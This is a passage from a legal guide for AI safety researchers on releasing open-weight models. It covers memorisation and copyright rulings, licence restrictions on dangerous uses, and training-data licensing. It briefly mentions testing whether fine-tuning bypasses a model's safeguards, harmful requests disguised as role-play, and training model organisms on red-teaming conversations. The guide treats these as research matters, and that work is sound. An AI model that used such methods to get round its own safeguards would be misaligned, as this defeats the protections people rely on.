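Bommarito argued that his weights were a compressed version of the kernel. He asked whether a person could delete 5% of a program's files, compress the rest into an archive and change the licence. His model complied with the draft definition, and he wanted the Open Source Initiative to set stricter requirements for training data. When nobody took up the example, he gave another, in which GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, reproduced code from a much later version of Linux.

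Critics can fairly object that no useful model resembles this one. Bommarito trained it only to recite, and it had ample room to do so, since its five million weights take up about 20 MB at four bytes each. Ordinary models retain only a small part of their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022), which Bommarito cited, found that larger models memorise more and that models memorise more when passages recur in the training data. Repetition matters to safety researchers because fine-tuning often takes a model through the same small dataset several times.

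### Getty v. Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, the English High Court ruled in a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the weights, which people in the UK could download, were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

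The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a downloadable file, can be an infringing copy. She rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs and never had. The training images influenced the values of the weights, but in her view that did not make the weights a copy of the images. Getty won a limited trade mark claim over generated pictures that reproduced its watermark.

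Arithmetic supports the judge's view of the model as a whole. Early versions of Stable Diffusion took up about 4 GB and were trained on roughly two billion images, which leaves about two bytes per image. But in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 of the images that occurred most often in the training data, and obtained about a hundred near-copies. It would therefore be more accurate to say that Stable Diffusion stores almost none of its training images.

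Norton Rose Fulbright's *Germany delivers landmark copyright ruling against OpenAI* describes the Getty judgment as narrowly framed. The judgment left open whether training within the UK would infringe copyright. Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal was still pending when Legal 500 published *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* on 23 November 2026.

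### The two Munich judgments

A week after the High Court's ruling, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result for song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI and presented simple prompts that repeatedly led ChatGPT to output identical or nearly identical lyrics, according to Osler's *German and U.K. courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*. The court reasoned that chance could not explain these results, so the model must have memorised the lyrics and contain reproductions of them. gunnercooke's *AI in the sights* names the models as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

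The court treated the weights and the chatbot's answers as separate infringements and refused to apply the German exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as allowing training under that exception as long as the model does not memorise the works. On that reading, a developer who trained lawfully could still infringe copyright by publishing the weights.

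The same court extended its reasoning to music in 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the incriminating outputs. According to Conventus Law, the court answered that a prompt steers a model only if it contains suggestions that push the model towards a particular result. Repeating a neutral prompt does not steer the model, because the parameters and probabilities stay the same. The court accepted one matching output per song as sufficient proof and declined to appoint an expert, since Suno had offered no other explanation for the matches.

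In Suno's case, the court also held that EU law's ban on unauthorised reproduction "by any means and in any form" covers songs stored as probability values on a server. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which also discard some of the original. It lists several infringements, including memorisation in the model and communication to the public by offering the model. Suno sells access to a service, but the finding on communication to the public would apply at least as naturally to a researcher who uploads the weights themselves.

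Okoń reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that legal scholars mostly agree with the Munich court that memorisation is reproduction. Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine disagree, because nobody can identify a particular work within the parameters. Their argument does distinguish a model from an MP3 file, which holds one recording in a known place, but it is less persuasive when a short, neutral prompt reliably brings out the whole text. It would barely help Bommarito, whose entire model is devoted to a single work.

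The English and German decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Osler points out that the High Court had no evidence of simple prompts producing near-copies of Getty's pictures, whereas GEMA's case rested on evidence of this kind. The two claimants also relied on different laws, Getty on a rule about importing infringing copies and GEMA on the general right of reproduction. A claimant in London who could get an open-weight model to reproduce her book would have a stronger case than Getty had. Both Munich decisions come from a court of first instance, so they do not bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere.

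### The United States

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. In 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed as "nonsensical" the argument that Meta's Llama models were themselves adaptations of the plaintiffs' books, but in 2024 another federal judge in the state allowed artists to proceed with a claim that Stable Diffusion contained their works. Both judges were ruling before trial on whether the claims were plausible.

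Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper also address this question in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). They find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful, because a language model may or may not produce a memorised passage when a user asks for it. They predict that US courts will take a functional approach and treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. The same weights could then be a copy of one novel and not of another. They call the predicted result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley previously represented AI companies in several of the cases they discuss and had no clients as of July 2026, and the prediction does not especially favour the industry.

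"Straightforward" will be difficult to define, because one user may get a passage by typing its title while another needs the first page of the book and a thousand attempts. Open weights make extraction easier, because anyone can make unlimited attempts and inspect the probability of each word. A company that sells access can filter out long quotations, but a researcher who publishes weights cannot make everyone keep the filter. The same model might therefore pass the test when offered as a service but fail it when its weights are published.

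### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide whether weights can be a copy, and its first generative AI case may not settle the question. In that case, the Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The company relies on a special EU right for press publishers and does not claim copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Its main complaint is that the chatbot fetched articles from the web and reused them in its answers, which can happen whatever the weights contain.

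Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he addresses the trained model separately, as part of a discussion of the acts of reproduction involved in training. He considers the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He therefore advises the Court to leave them aside and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. The opinion does not bind the Court, and the case is pending. If the judges follow his advice, the Munich reasoning will remain untested at EU level until another case raises the issue.

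### What the MIT label on the Linux model can grant

Bommarito's model would almost certainly contain a copy of the kernel under the Munich court's reasoning, and it would also satisfy Lemley and Cooper's test. An English court would first have to decide whether the model stores the kernel, but it would have much stronger evidence than Getty had.

If the weights are a copy of the kernel's code, the MIT licence covers only Bommarito's own rights in them, and he may have none. The kernel's contributors hold the copyright in their code and let others distribute it only on the GPL's terms. A company that relied on the MIT label and built the model into a closed product could infringe that copyright, and ignorance is not a defence to infringement in the United States. Because of the licence's disclaimer, the company probably could not recover its losses from Bommarito. He could avoid the problem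 by publishing the model under the GPL with the kernel's notices and source code.

Most safety releases contain far less of other people's work, but the same limit applies. A research group needs the copyright owner's permission or a legal exception for any passage the model can recite, and its users may need one too.

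## Can a licence forbid dangerous uses of open weights?

A developer who releases a model under the MIT licence cannot forbid dangerous uses of it. The licence lets anyone deal in the Software "without restriction", including someone who wants to write malware, although that person still has to obey the criminal law. Apache 2.0 sets conditions on distributing a model but doesn't restrict what it is used for. Developers who want to prohibit particular uses need different terms, and they usually have to show that users agreed to them.

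### Why open source licences allow every use

The Open Source Initiative approves only licences that meet its Open Source Definition, which bars any restriction on using a program in a specific field of endeavour. The definition gives business and genetic research as examples. Developers who combine hundreds of components therefore don't have to check each one for forbidden uses.

The definition is a private standard, so a developer can lawfully add a prohibition to the MIT text, but the result is no longer the MIT licence. The programmer Douglas Crockford added a sentence requiring people to use his software for good and not for evil. He later said that a company's lawyers had asked for an exception because they couldn't be sure what its customers would do, and that he granted it. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation told its projects to stop including code under this licence.

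Sijbrandij (2023), a co-founder of the code-hosting company GitLab, understands why some developers want to restrict harmful uses of AI, but thinks that calling licences with such restrictions open misleads people. In *AI weights are not open "source"*, he suggests calling them "ethical" licences instead.

### Responsible AI licences

Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, grant most of the freedoms of a permissive licence but attach a list of forbidden uses. BigScience wrote one for BLOOM in 2022, and Stable Diffusion's developers adopted a similar one, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. The prohibitions include breaking the law, exploiting minors and generating verifiably false information to harm others.

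Anyone who distributes the weights or a derivative must include the licence's list of prohibited uses as an enforceable term in their own agreement with recipients. Unlike under a share-alike licence, the other terms need not carry over, so a company can sell a fine-tuned version on commercial terms if its contract repeats the list. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M also counts a model distilled from the original's outputs as a derivative.

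A safety group that fine-tunes a RAIL model therefore cannot release the result under the plain MIT licence, because that licence does not include the RAIL's prohibitions. The group has to use a RAIL or write terms that include the prohibitions.

### Community licences and commercial thresholds

Some companies write their own terms and call them a community licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy, which it makes part of the licence. If they break the policy, Meta can end their permission to use the model and require them to delete it. Users must also display "Built with Llama" when they distribute the model or a product that contains it, and a new model trained with Llama's help must have a name that starts with "Llama".

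Some restrictions in these policies don't concern harmful conduct. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. They can still use finished products that contain the models. A safety researcher who lives in Berlin therefore has no permission from Meta to fine-tune Llama 4, even for a harmless project.

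Community licences often have a commercial threshold too. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.2 had to ask for a separate licence. Meta set a much lower threshold, for a narrower activity, when it published Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Financial Express, if a business and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, the business must notify Meta and sign a commercial agreement before it sells access to the model through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software use it. Users may distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open.

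Meta's threshold of $20 million in annual revenue is twelve times lower than Moonshot's threshold for Kimi K2.5, which is $20 million in monthly revenue. A company that crosses Meta's threshold has to negotiate with Meta, whereas Moonshot only requires companies above its threshold to display the model's name.

These commercial terms determine who pays Meta and have little to do with dangerous uses. Meta says it dealt with the risks of open weights through additional safety training. It also varies how much it releases. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the smaller Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, while Meta wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Withholding the weights prevents far more misuse than any licence could.

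### A policy beside a permissive licence

Other developers publish an acceptable use policy but release the weights under a standard permissive licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy that met its criteria, and 307 had a permissive licence.

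The 106 do not include Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up another 96 of the 500. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences, which are mostly Apache 2.0, mention it. If we count Qwen, then for almost half of the models with a policy, a person could easily download the weights without seeing the policy.

All five policies that Chae and colleagues compare prohibit infringing or harmful uses, breaking the law and deception. They differ in their other prohibitions and in what the developer can do about a breach:

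| Model | Position of the policy | Other restrictions | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Part of the licence | Failing to disclose dangers; certain third-party tools | Ending the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | Part of the terms of use | Sexually explicit content | Restricting use |
| DeepSeek, under its own licence | Attached to the licence | Military use, personal data, automated decisions, discrimination, exploitation | Restricting use |
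| Qwen | Separate from the licence | High-risk uses, platform abuse, protection of minors | Warnings, removal and similar steps |
| Stable Diffusion | Part of its RAIL | Personal data, automated decisions, discrimination, exploitation, medical and legal uses | Restricting use |

Qwen's penalties suit an online service, where the company can suspend an account. They make little sense for weights on somebody else's computer.

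OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0 with a very short usage policy that asks users to comply with applicable law. This avoids most of the conflict between the policy and the licence but adds very little protection, because people have to obey the law anyway.

### When the policy and the licence conflict

Suppose a company releases a model under Apache 2.0, but its website policy forbids automated legal advice. Somebody reads the licence and uses the weights to build a legal chatbot. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence would often override the policy, because it grants broad rights unconditionally and gives a complete list of what distributors must do. They also cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 as making acceptance of the licence optional, but that section deals with warranties. They may have been thinking of section 9 of GPLv3. Their conclusion doesn't depend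 on this point.

The conflict is even clearer under MIT, which expressly permits use without restriction. US courts also tend to interpret ambiguous terms against whoever drafted them, which here would be the developer. Because the Apache permission is irrevocable, a developer cannot take back rights that people already have by publishing a policy a year after the release.

The developer would have a better case if the user had separately promised to follow the policy, because a person can promise not to do something that a copyright licence allows. But the developer would have to prove that the user made that promise.

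US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a person clicks to accept, but they are much more sceptical of "browsewrap" terms, which a website merely links to. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had clicked a button to download a free program, and the page mentioned the licence terms only further down, out of view unless they scrolled. The appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in those terms. The users had never clicked to accept them, although Chae and colleagues describe the case as a ruling against clickwrap.

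The link was more visible in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). Kevin Nguyen sued the bookseller for cancelling his order for two discounted tablets, and the company relied on an arbitration clause in its terms of use. Every page of its website linked to these terms, near the buttons he clicked to complete the purchase. The court held that the link was not enough to bind him because the website did not prompt him to read or accept the terms. A policy such as Qwen's is even less likely to bind users, since someone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face may never visit the developer's website.

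Actual knowledge of the terms can change the result. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company queried a database every day and received the owner's terms with each answer. The court held that the company had accepted the terms by continuing to use the service. A company whose lawyers have read a model's usage policy might also be held to have accepted it, although the company doesn't have to return to the developer once it has the weights.

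Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* states that anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy, but this wording is unlikely to bind someone who got an unofficial copy that did not include the policy.

### What a developer could win

A developer who proves that a user agreed to a prohibition and broke it may still have only a contract claim. Blizzard, the publisher of World of Warcraft, banned automated play. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that players who used a bot broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the ban was unrelated to the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying and distribution. Otherwise, the court reasoned, software companies could turn any conduct they disliked into copyright infringement.

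A ban on using weights to write disinformation resembles the ban on bots. The developer would have to show its own losses, but the main victims would be other people. The result could be different for someone who redistributes a RAIL model without its list of prohibitions, because distribution is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Ending the licence may also help, since a user who keeps copying the weights afterwards does so without permission. But both arguments work only if copyright protects the weights.

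### Combining cards, policies and licences

Chae and colleagues propose that developers use a safety card to inform users, a standard acceptable use policy to set out forbidden uses, and a licence written for weights to make the policy binding.

The proposed safety card would identify the base model and any other models that supplied training data or feedback. It would describe the safety training and report how the model responded to specific kinds of misuse, such as harmful requests disguised as role-play. Benchmark scores would be optional.

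The licence is a revised version of Apache 2.0. It replaces "Work" with "Model", covers copyright and any other rights in the weights, and states that the developer grants no rights in the training data. A new section requires users to follow the attached policy "notwithstanding" the general permission, so the policy prevails if the two conflict. The section also lets the developer end the licence immediately after a material breach. Distributors must pass on the licence, so the policy also applies to later recipients. Such a licence would not meet the Open Source Definition, and a developer who used it might lose the exemptions that the EU's AI Act gives to open source releases.

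The draft has some problems, most of which come from borrowing Meta's terms. Anyone who uses the model to train another and distributes the new model must begin its name with the original's name, which is impossible for someone who uses two models with this requirement. Chae and colleagues also adopt the Llama 4 policy instead of writing their own. A developer who copied it unedited would exclude people in the EU from multimodal models, which presumably isn't the intention.

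The policy also conflicts with the safety card. Llama 4's terms forbid users to remove or circumvent safety measures, while the card is where developers report whether testing has confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the model's safeguards. The developers could run this test on their own model, but an outside researcher who repeated it to check their result would appear to break the licence.

Chae and colleagues expect objections from researchers and reply that explicit rules would reduce legal uncertainty. Precise rules might reduce it, but the ban on circumventing safety measures would create uncertainty for people who study how safeguards fail. An exception for security and safety research would help if researchers could rely on it without asking permission.

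They also discuss the difficulty of enforcement. They suggest that hosting sites should require users to acknowledge safety information before downloading, help communities report misuse, and remove models repeatedly associated with it. They have no evidence yet that these measures reduce misuse, and list how to measure the effect as an open question.

### The case against restrictions

The Free Software Foundation, which promotes users' freedom to run, study and change software, objects on principle to the Llama 3.1 licence. Its statement, reproduced in Tux Machines' *Llama 3.1 Community License is not a free software license* (2025), argues that the licence gives Meta powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, and urges people not to use software released under it. Meta's treatment of military use lends this argument some support. Its policy forbade military uses,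 but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, which it could do without any public process.

Critics also argue that vague prohibitions mainly deter law-abiding users, since criminals will ignore them. A university lawyer may stop a legitimate experiment because the policy bans circumventing safety measures. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers to send a detailed request if they are unsure whether a use is allowed, or know that it isn't. This helps groups that have time to wait, but it means researchers may need Meta's permission to investigate weaknesses in its model.

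Malicious users can ignore a licence's terms, and the developer may never find out. A company that sells access to a model can inspect requests and close accounts, but it cannot see what people do with weights they run on their own computers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. Meta learned of the project only because the researchers had published papers about it, and had no practical way to take the weights back.

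People who favour new licences sometimes have risks other than dangerous uses in mind. In 2023 Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, argued that licences should change because AI models involve more risk than ordinary software. The risk she describes in SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* is that a model trained on large amounts of outside data will produce something that infringes copyright, which a ban on weapons development would not prevent.

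### What a restriction can still do

Licence restrictions work better against companies than against anonymous individuals. A company has lawyers who read licences, assets that a court can reach and customers who may object to a breach. Muse Spark Open is available through hosting companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, which run the model on their own servers. They can refuse customers in a way that Meta cannot. A licence or commercial agreement that obliges hosts to prohibit certain uses can control some of the misuse through their services. It doesn't affect people who run the model themselves, but few individuals can afford the hardware for a model with 816 billion parameters.

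A restriction can also support a request to remove a model from a hosting site. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading the leaked weights of its first LLaMA model, and GitHub removed the tool. The weights continued to circulate elsewhere. Such a notice depends on a copyright claim, so it can be challenged if copyright does not protect weights. The site can also act under its own rules, and a clear breach of the model's terms makes that decision easier to justify. If the developer chose the MIT licence, even using the model to cause serious harm does not breach its terms.

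Finally, a policy states what the developer considers misuse, which can influence users who want to behave responsibly even if no court would enforce it. A safety group that uses the MIT licence can do the same by listing unsuitable uses in its model card. It should word the list as a request or warning, because a sentence such as "you may not use this model commercially" contradicts the licence and leaves careful users unsure which to follow.

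## What may be released after fine-tuning on other people's datasets?

A safety group that publishes a fine-tuned model sets the terms for its users, but it may also have to follow the terms of the datasets it trained on. Lawyers disagree about which of those terms still apply to the model's weights after training.

### Four layers of rights and terms

Someone who selects and arranges material for a dataset can own copyright in the selection, even if they wrote none of the contents. In the EU they may also have the database right. These rights cover the dataset as a compilation, and they may be the only ones the compiler can license.

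The individual items in a dataset can belong to people other than its compiler. If a dataset contains answers from a forum whose users license their posts on share-alike terms, those users remain the licensors of their answers, whatever licence the compiler puts on the collection. An author who attached no licence has reserved all rights, though many people who download the text assume the opposite.

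A chatbot may have written some of the items. Its provider often claims no copyright in them, but the customer who generated them agreed to terms of service that may forbid some kinds of training.

The base model's licence also applies to any release of the full weights, however clean the data are.

Books3 shows that a dataset's licence may not cover the works in it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2026) describes it as a package of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik that circulated under an MIT label. The label could cover the work of converting the books to plain text, but not the books themselves, because none of the rights holders had agreed to it. The Danish Rights Alliance forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, after several companies had trained models on it.

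Ordinary datasets raise a milder form of the same problem. The popular model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings, is labelled Apache 2.0. Its developers declare 21 training datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found that nine of these had no declared licence and three were under share-alike terms.

### When the data licence seems to settle the matter

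The simplest position is that a researcher with a suitable licence for the data needs nothing more. The Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin, takes roughly this view of Creative Commons licences, the standard licences that many open projects use for text, images and data. Developers may train on the works without asking each author, as long as they follow the licence terms. The licences are irrevocable, so an author who later dislikes AI cannot withdraw permission.

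People who choose an open licence know that strangers will use their work in ways they did not foresee, and the licence lets those strangers do so without asking first. If a safety group hires writers, obtains the rights to their work and publishes the resulting dialogues under the MIT licence, a second group can train a model on them and release it without looking further into copyright.

A dataset's licence can grant only the rights its publisher holds, as Books3 showed. The condition "provided they respect the licence terms" also settles little when those terms were written for copies and translations rather than trained models. Adding a permissive licence's notice to a model repository takes a minute, but a share-alike licence is harder to follow because the developer must first decide whether the model is an adaptation of the dataset.

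### Whether training triggers share-alike and non-commercial terms

Creative Commons licences draw on four elements. BY requires credit to the author, SA requires any shared adaptations to carry the same licence, NC allows only non-commercial use, and ND forbids sharing adaptations. Creative Commons, which writes the licences, says they apply only where someone needs copyright permission. If an exception in copyright law covers the training, the developer does not have to follow the licence conditions.

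Where permission is necessary, the requirements for credit and share-alike and the ban on adaptations apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. The non-commercial restriction covers every use that needs permission, including copying the data onto a private computer. A group that trains on CC BY-SA text and never publishes the model therefore has no share-alike duty. A company that does the same with CC BY-NC text may already have broken the licence.

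Version 4.0 of the licences defines adapted material as material derived from the original and modified in a way that needs the copyright owner's permission. Many developers argue that a trained model doesn't meet this definition. Training makes small numerical adjustments in response to millions of words, and ordinarily nobody can find an author's sentences in the result. A table of word frequencies calculated from a novel is derived from the novel, but nobody would call it an adaptation. On this view, the share-alike condition doesn't apply to the weights.

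Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) gives this position considerable support, since the organisation has good reason to want its licences to apply. It concludes that copyright law often permits AI training, so the licence conditions have limited application. It also advises authors against choosing a stricter licence to keep their work out of training sets, because that would do little to stop developers and might prevent translations they would welcome.

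The argument fails for text a model has memorised, if courts follow the Munich judgments on song lyrics. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) describes memorisation as generally uncommon, but repeated training on a small dataset makes it more likely. According to the organisation's guidance, the only way to detect memorisation at present is to find outputs that closely resemble the originals. A group that doesn't look for such outputs therefore cannot know whether its release contains share-alike data.

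Kacper Szkalej and Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam studied the question under EU law in a report on share-alike licences and machine learning. According to Open Future's *The Impact of Share Alike/CopyLeft Licensing on Generative AI*, they trace the difficulty mainly to the design of the licences, including the concepts of adapted material and "technical modification". Version 4.0 lets users make technical changes needed to use a work in another format, and such changes do not create adapted material. Converting text into tokens, which software can reverse, plausibly counts as such a change, but training fits the description poorly. Even if training did count, the developer would still have to meet some conditions, because a work in a new format is still the licensed work and its author is still entitled to credit.

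Creative Commons advises cautious developers to credit the data with at least a link to the source, and to release a model trained on share-alike material under the same licence. It also advises them to avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model, if the data are NC, and not to use ND material. It says this advice probably goes further than the law requires.

Many safety researchers work at universities, which have their own legal exceptions. UK law lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract cannot take this right away. EU law has a similar exception for research organisations. Both exceptions cover copying for analysis, but neither permits publishing somebody else's text, so they are of little help if the published weights contain it.

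### Fair use after Bartz and Ross

In the United States the main exception is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They give particular weight to whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used for training. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use but that saving more than seven million pirated books to a "central library" was not, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B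 Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026).

Anthropic had also downloaded Books3, but the judge certified a class only for books from two larger pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Jewitt and colleagues connect Books3 with the settlement because liability depended on where the copies came from. For a researcher choosing data, the lesson is that an MIT label doesn't make a pirated copy lawful, and even if training on the copy is lawful, downloading it may not be.

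The ruling on training is more fragile than Anthropic's public statements suggest. It came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it, and the settlement means no appeal court will review it in this case. Some authors opted out of the settlement and are still suing. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case but thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

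On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeal court to rule on AI training and fair use, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It first filed the opinion under seal, so early reports gave the result without the reasoning. *3rd Circ. Westlaw AI Ruling Offers Tactics For Fair Use Fights* (Scott, 2026) notes that the opinion has since become public.

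Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of points of law in a judgment. Ross wanted to build a competing search engine for lawyers and hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with relevant passages from judgments, and the contractor used Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. Ross trained its software on the memos and never showed the headnotes to users. According to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, the trial court ruled on 2,243 headnotes that an expert had identified as copied.

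The appeal court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, because the editors chose which points to summarise and how to word them. It then rejected fair use:

- Purpose: Ross used the headnotes commercially, to help lawyers find relevant law, which is what Westlaw uses them for. The court called this at most minimally transformative.
- Nature of the work: headnotes are mostly factual, which slightly favoured Ross.
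- Amount: Ross copied whole headnotes when it could have worked from the judgments, which are free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply to Ross's defence that it copied only at an intermediate stage: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."
- Market: Ross threatened Westlaw's existing business and also a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

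The last finding could matter a great deal, because if losing a possible licence fee for training counts as harm, almost any owner of a large dataset can claim it. But the court made this finding about a use it considered barely transformative, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* emphasises that Ross's product only returned passages from existing judgments. In a footnote, the court distinguished Ross's product from models that generate original text. The Justice Department has argued in a pending New York case against OpenAI that training such models is transformative. *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which artists are suing over image generators, is due for trial in April 2027.

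Ross asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Schliep, 2026, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court declined on 2 December (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). The case now returns to the trial court in Delaware for the remaining issues and damages.

*Ross* may be more relevant to safety classifiers than to chatbots, though commentators have mostly discussed chatbots. A classifier that labels a message as harmful doesn't generate original text, so its developer can't rely on the footnote. Suppose a company sells a moderation service and publishes sample explanations of its decisions, and a research group trains a free classifier on them. Like Ross, the group would be using the company's work to build a substitute for its service. A one-word label such as "harmful"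 is too slight for copyright, but a paragraph explaining the label would probably meet the low standard of originality that the headnotes met.

The group would still have a better case than Ross because its purpose is research and it charges nothing. Releasing the classifier under MIT weakens that advantage somewhat, since the company's competitors could then sell it.

### Should obligations follow the data?

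Some people think the law is wrong to focus on whether the weights contain a copy of the data. In their view, anyone who benefits from a dataset should pass on its conditions either way. Jewitt and colleagues call the loss of these conditions "license laundering" and report that restrictive terms seldom survive from the dataset to the finished application.

The argument is most persuasive for collective projects such as Wikipedia. Volunteers contributed on the understanding that anyone could use their work if they shared adaptations on the same terms. Szkalej and Senftleben write that many such projects rely on share-alike clauses to prevent misappropriation. If training removes the condition, companies can put the shared resource to one of its most valuable uses without contributing anything in return, and volunteers may lose interest in maintaining it.

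However, the proposal would be very hard to carry out with a mixed dataset. A model trained on both CC BY-SA text and code licensed only under version 2 of the GPL would need two licences, each requiring the whole model to be released under its own terms. A single share-alike paragraph among a billion would determine the model's licence. The proposal would also let a licence give authors more control than copyright law does, which Creative Commons has never claimed for its licences.

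"Laundering" also implies that an obligation was dropped, when there may have been none. Jewitt and colleagues compared licence labels, which they acknowledge don't establish the legal position. If an Apache 2.0 model was trained on a share-alike dataset, the labels would be the same whether its developers broke the dataset's licence, relied on an exception or produced a model that contains none of the text.

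Even if the obligations in a dataset's licence don't carry over to a model trained on it, the model's publisher can still say which datasets it used. Jewitt and colleagues recommend that publishers list their training datasets in the model's metadata and record each one's licence. This takes a research group very little effort, and it lets a company that has stricter lawyers or is subject to a different national law decide for itself.

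### Credit, consent and purpose

A release can be lawful and still treat people badly. In 2019 IBM used about a million Flickr photographs, all under Creative Commons licences, for a dataset meant to make face recognition more accurate across different groups of people. Some photographers were surprised to find their pictures in it, and the people in the pictures had usually not been asked. The photographer holds the copyright, and Creative Commons licences expressly exclude privacy rights. The example is useful for safety researchers because IBM's aim was respectable, and safety researchers also tend to assume that a good purpose will satisfy everybody.

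Credit is a smaller issue but comes up more often. Academic convention requires researchers to name the people who wrote their training data, even if no law does. Naming them also gives them evidence that their work was useful, which they may need for their next grant.

A dataset's stated purpose can also conflict with its licence. Anthropic published hh-rlhf, one of the best-known datasets in safety research, under the MIT licence in 2022. Much of it consists of pairs of chatbot responses, marked to show which one a paid worker preferred. The rest contains nearly 39,000 conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies.

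In the dataset card, Anthropic says the preference pairs are for training preference models, which score responses so that another model can learn from the scores. It warns against training a dialogue agent directly on the pairs, because the resulting model is likely to be harmful. It also says the red-teaming conversations are not meant for any fine-tuning.

When both responses in a pair are harmful, the preferred one may only be the less harmful of the two. A preference model learns from the comparison, but a chatbot trained to imitate the preferred response learns to produce harmful text.

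Anthropic's warning has no legal effect, because it is not a condition of the licence. Researchers who want a model organism might deliberately train on the red-teaming conversations because doing so produces bad behaviour. This does not go against the aim of the warning, which was to stop people from making harmful models by accident. A group that ignores the warning on purpose should say so in its model card, since the next user may not have read Anthropic's warning.

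Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, published in September 2026, leaves the organisation's advice on choosing a licence largely unchanged but accepts that licensing alone cannot deal with all the challenges of AI. To let authors express wishes that copyright cannot enforce, Creative Commons is developing CC Signals, a framework for telling AI developers what a data provider expects from them. Compliance is voluntary.

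### Chatbot outputs and clauses against rivals

Terms on chatbot outputs apply whether or not the outputs are copyrighted. OpenAI's terms of use have for years forbidden customers from using its output to develop competing models, and other companies have similar clauses. A customer who breaks such a clause may lose their account or face a claim for breach of contract.

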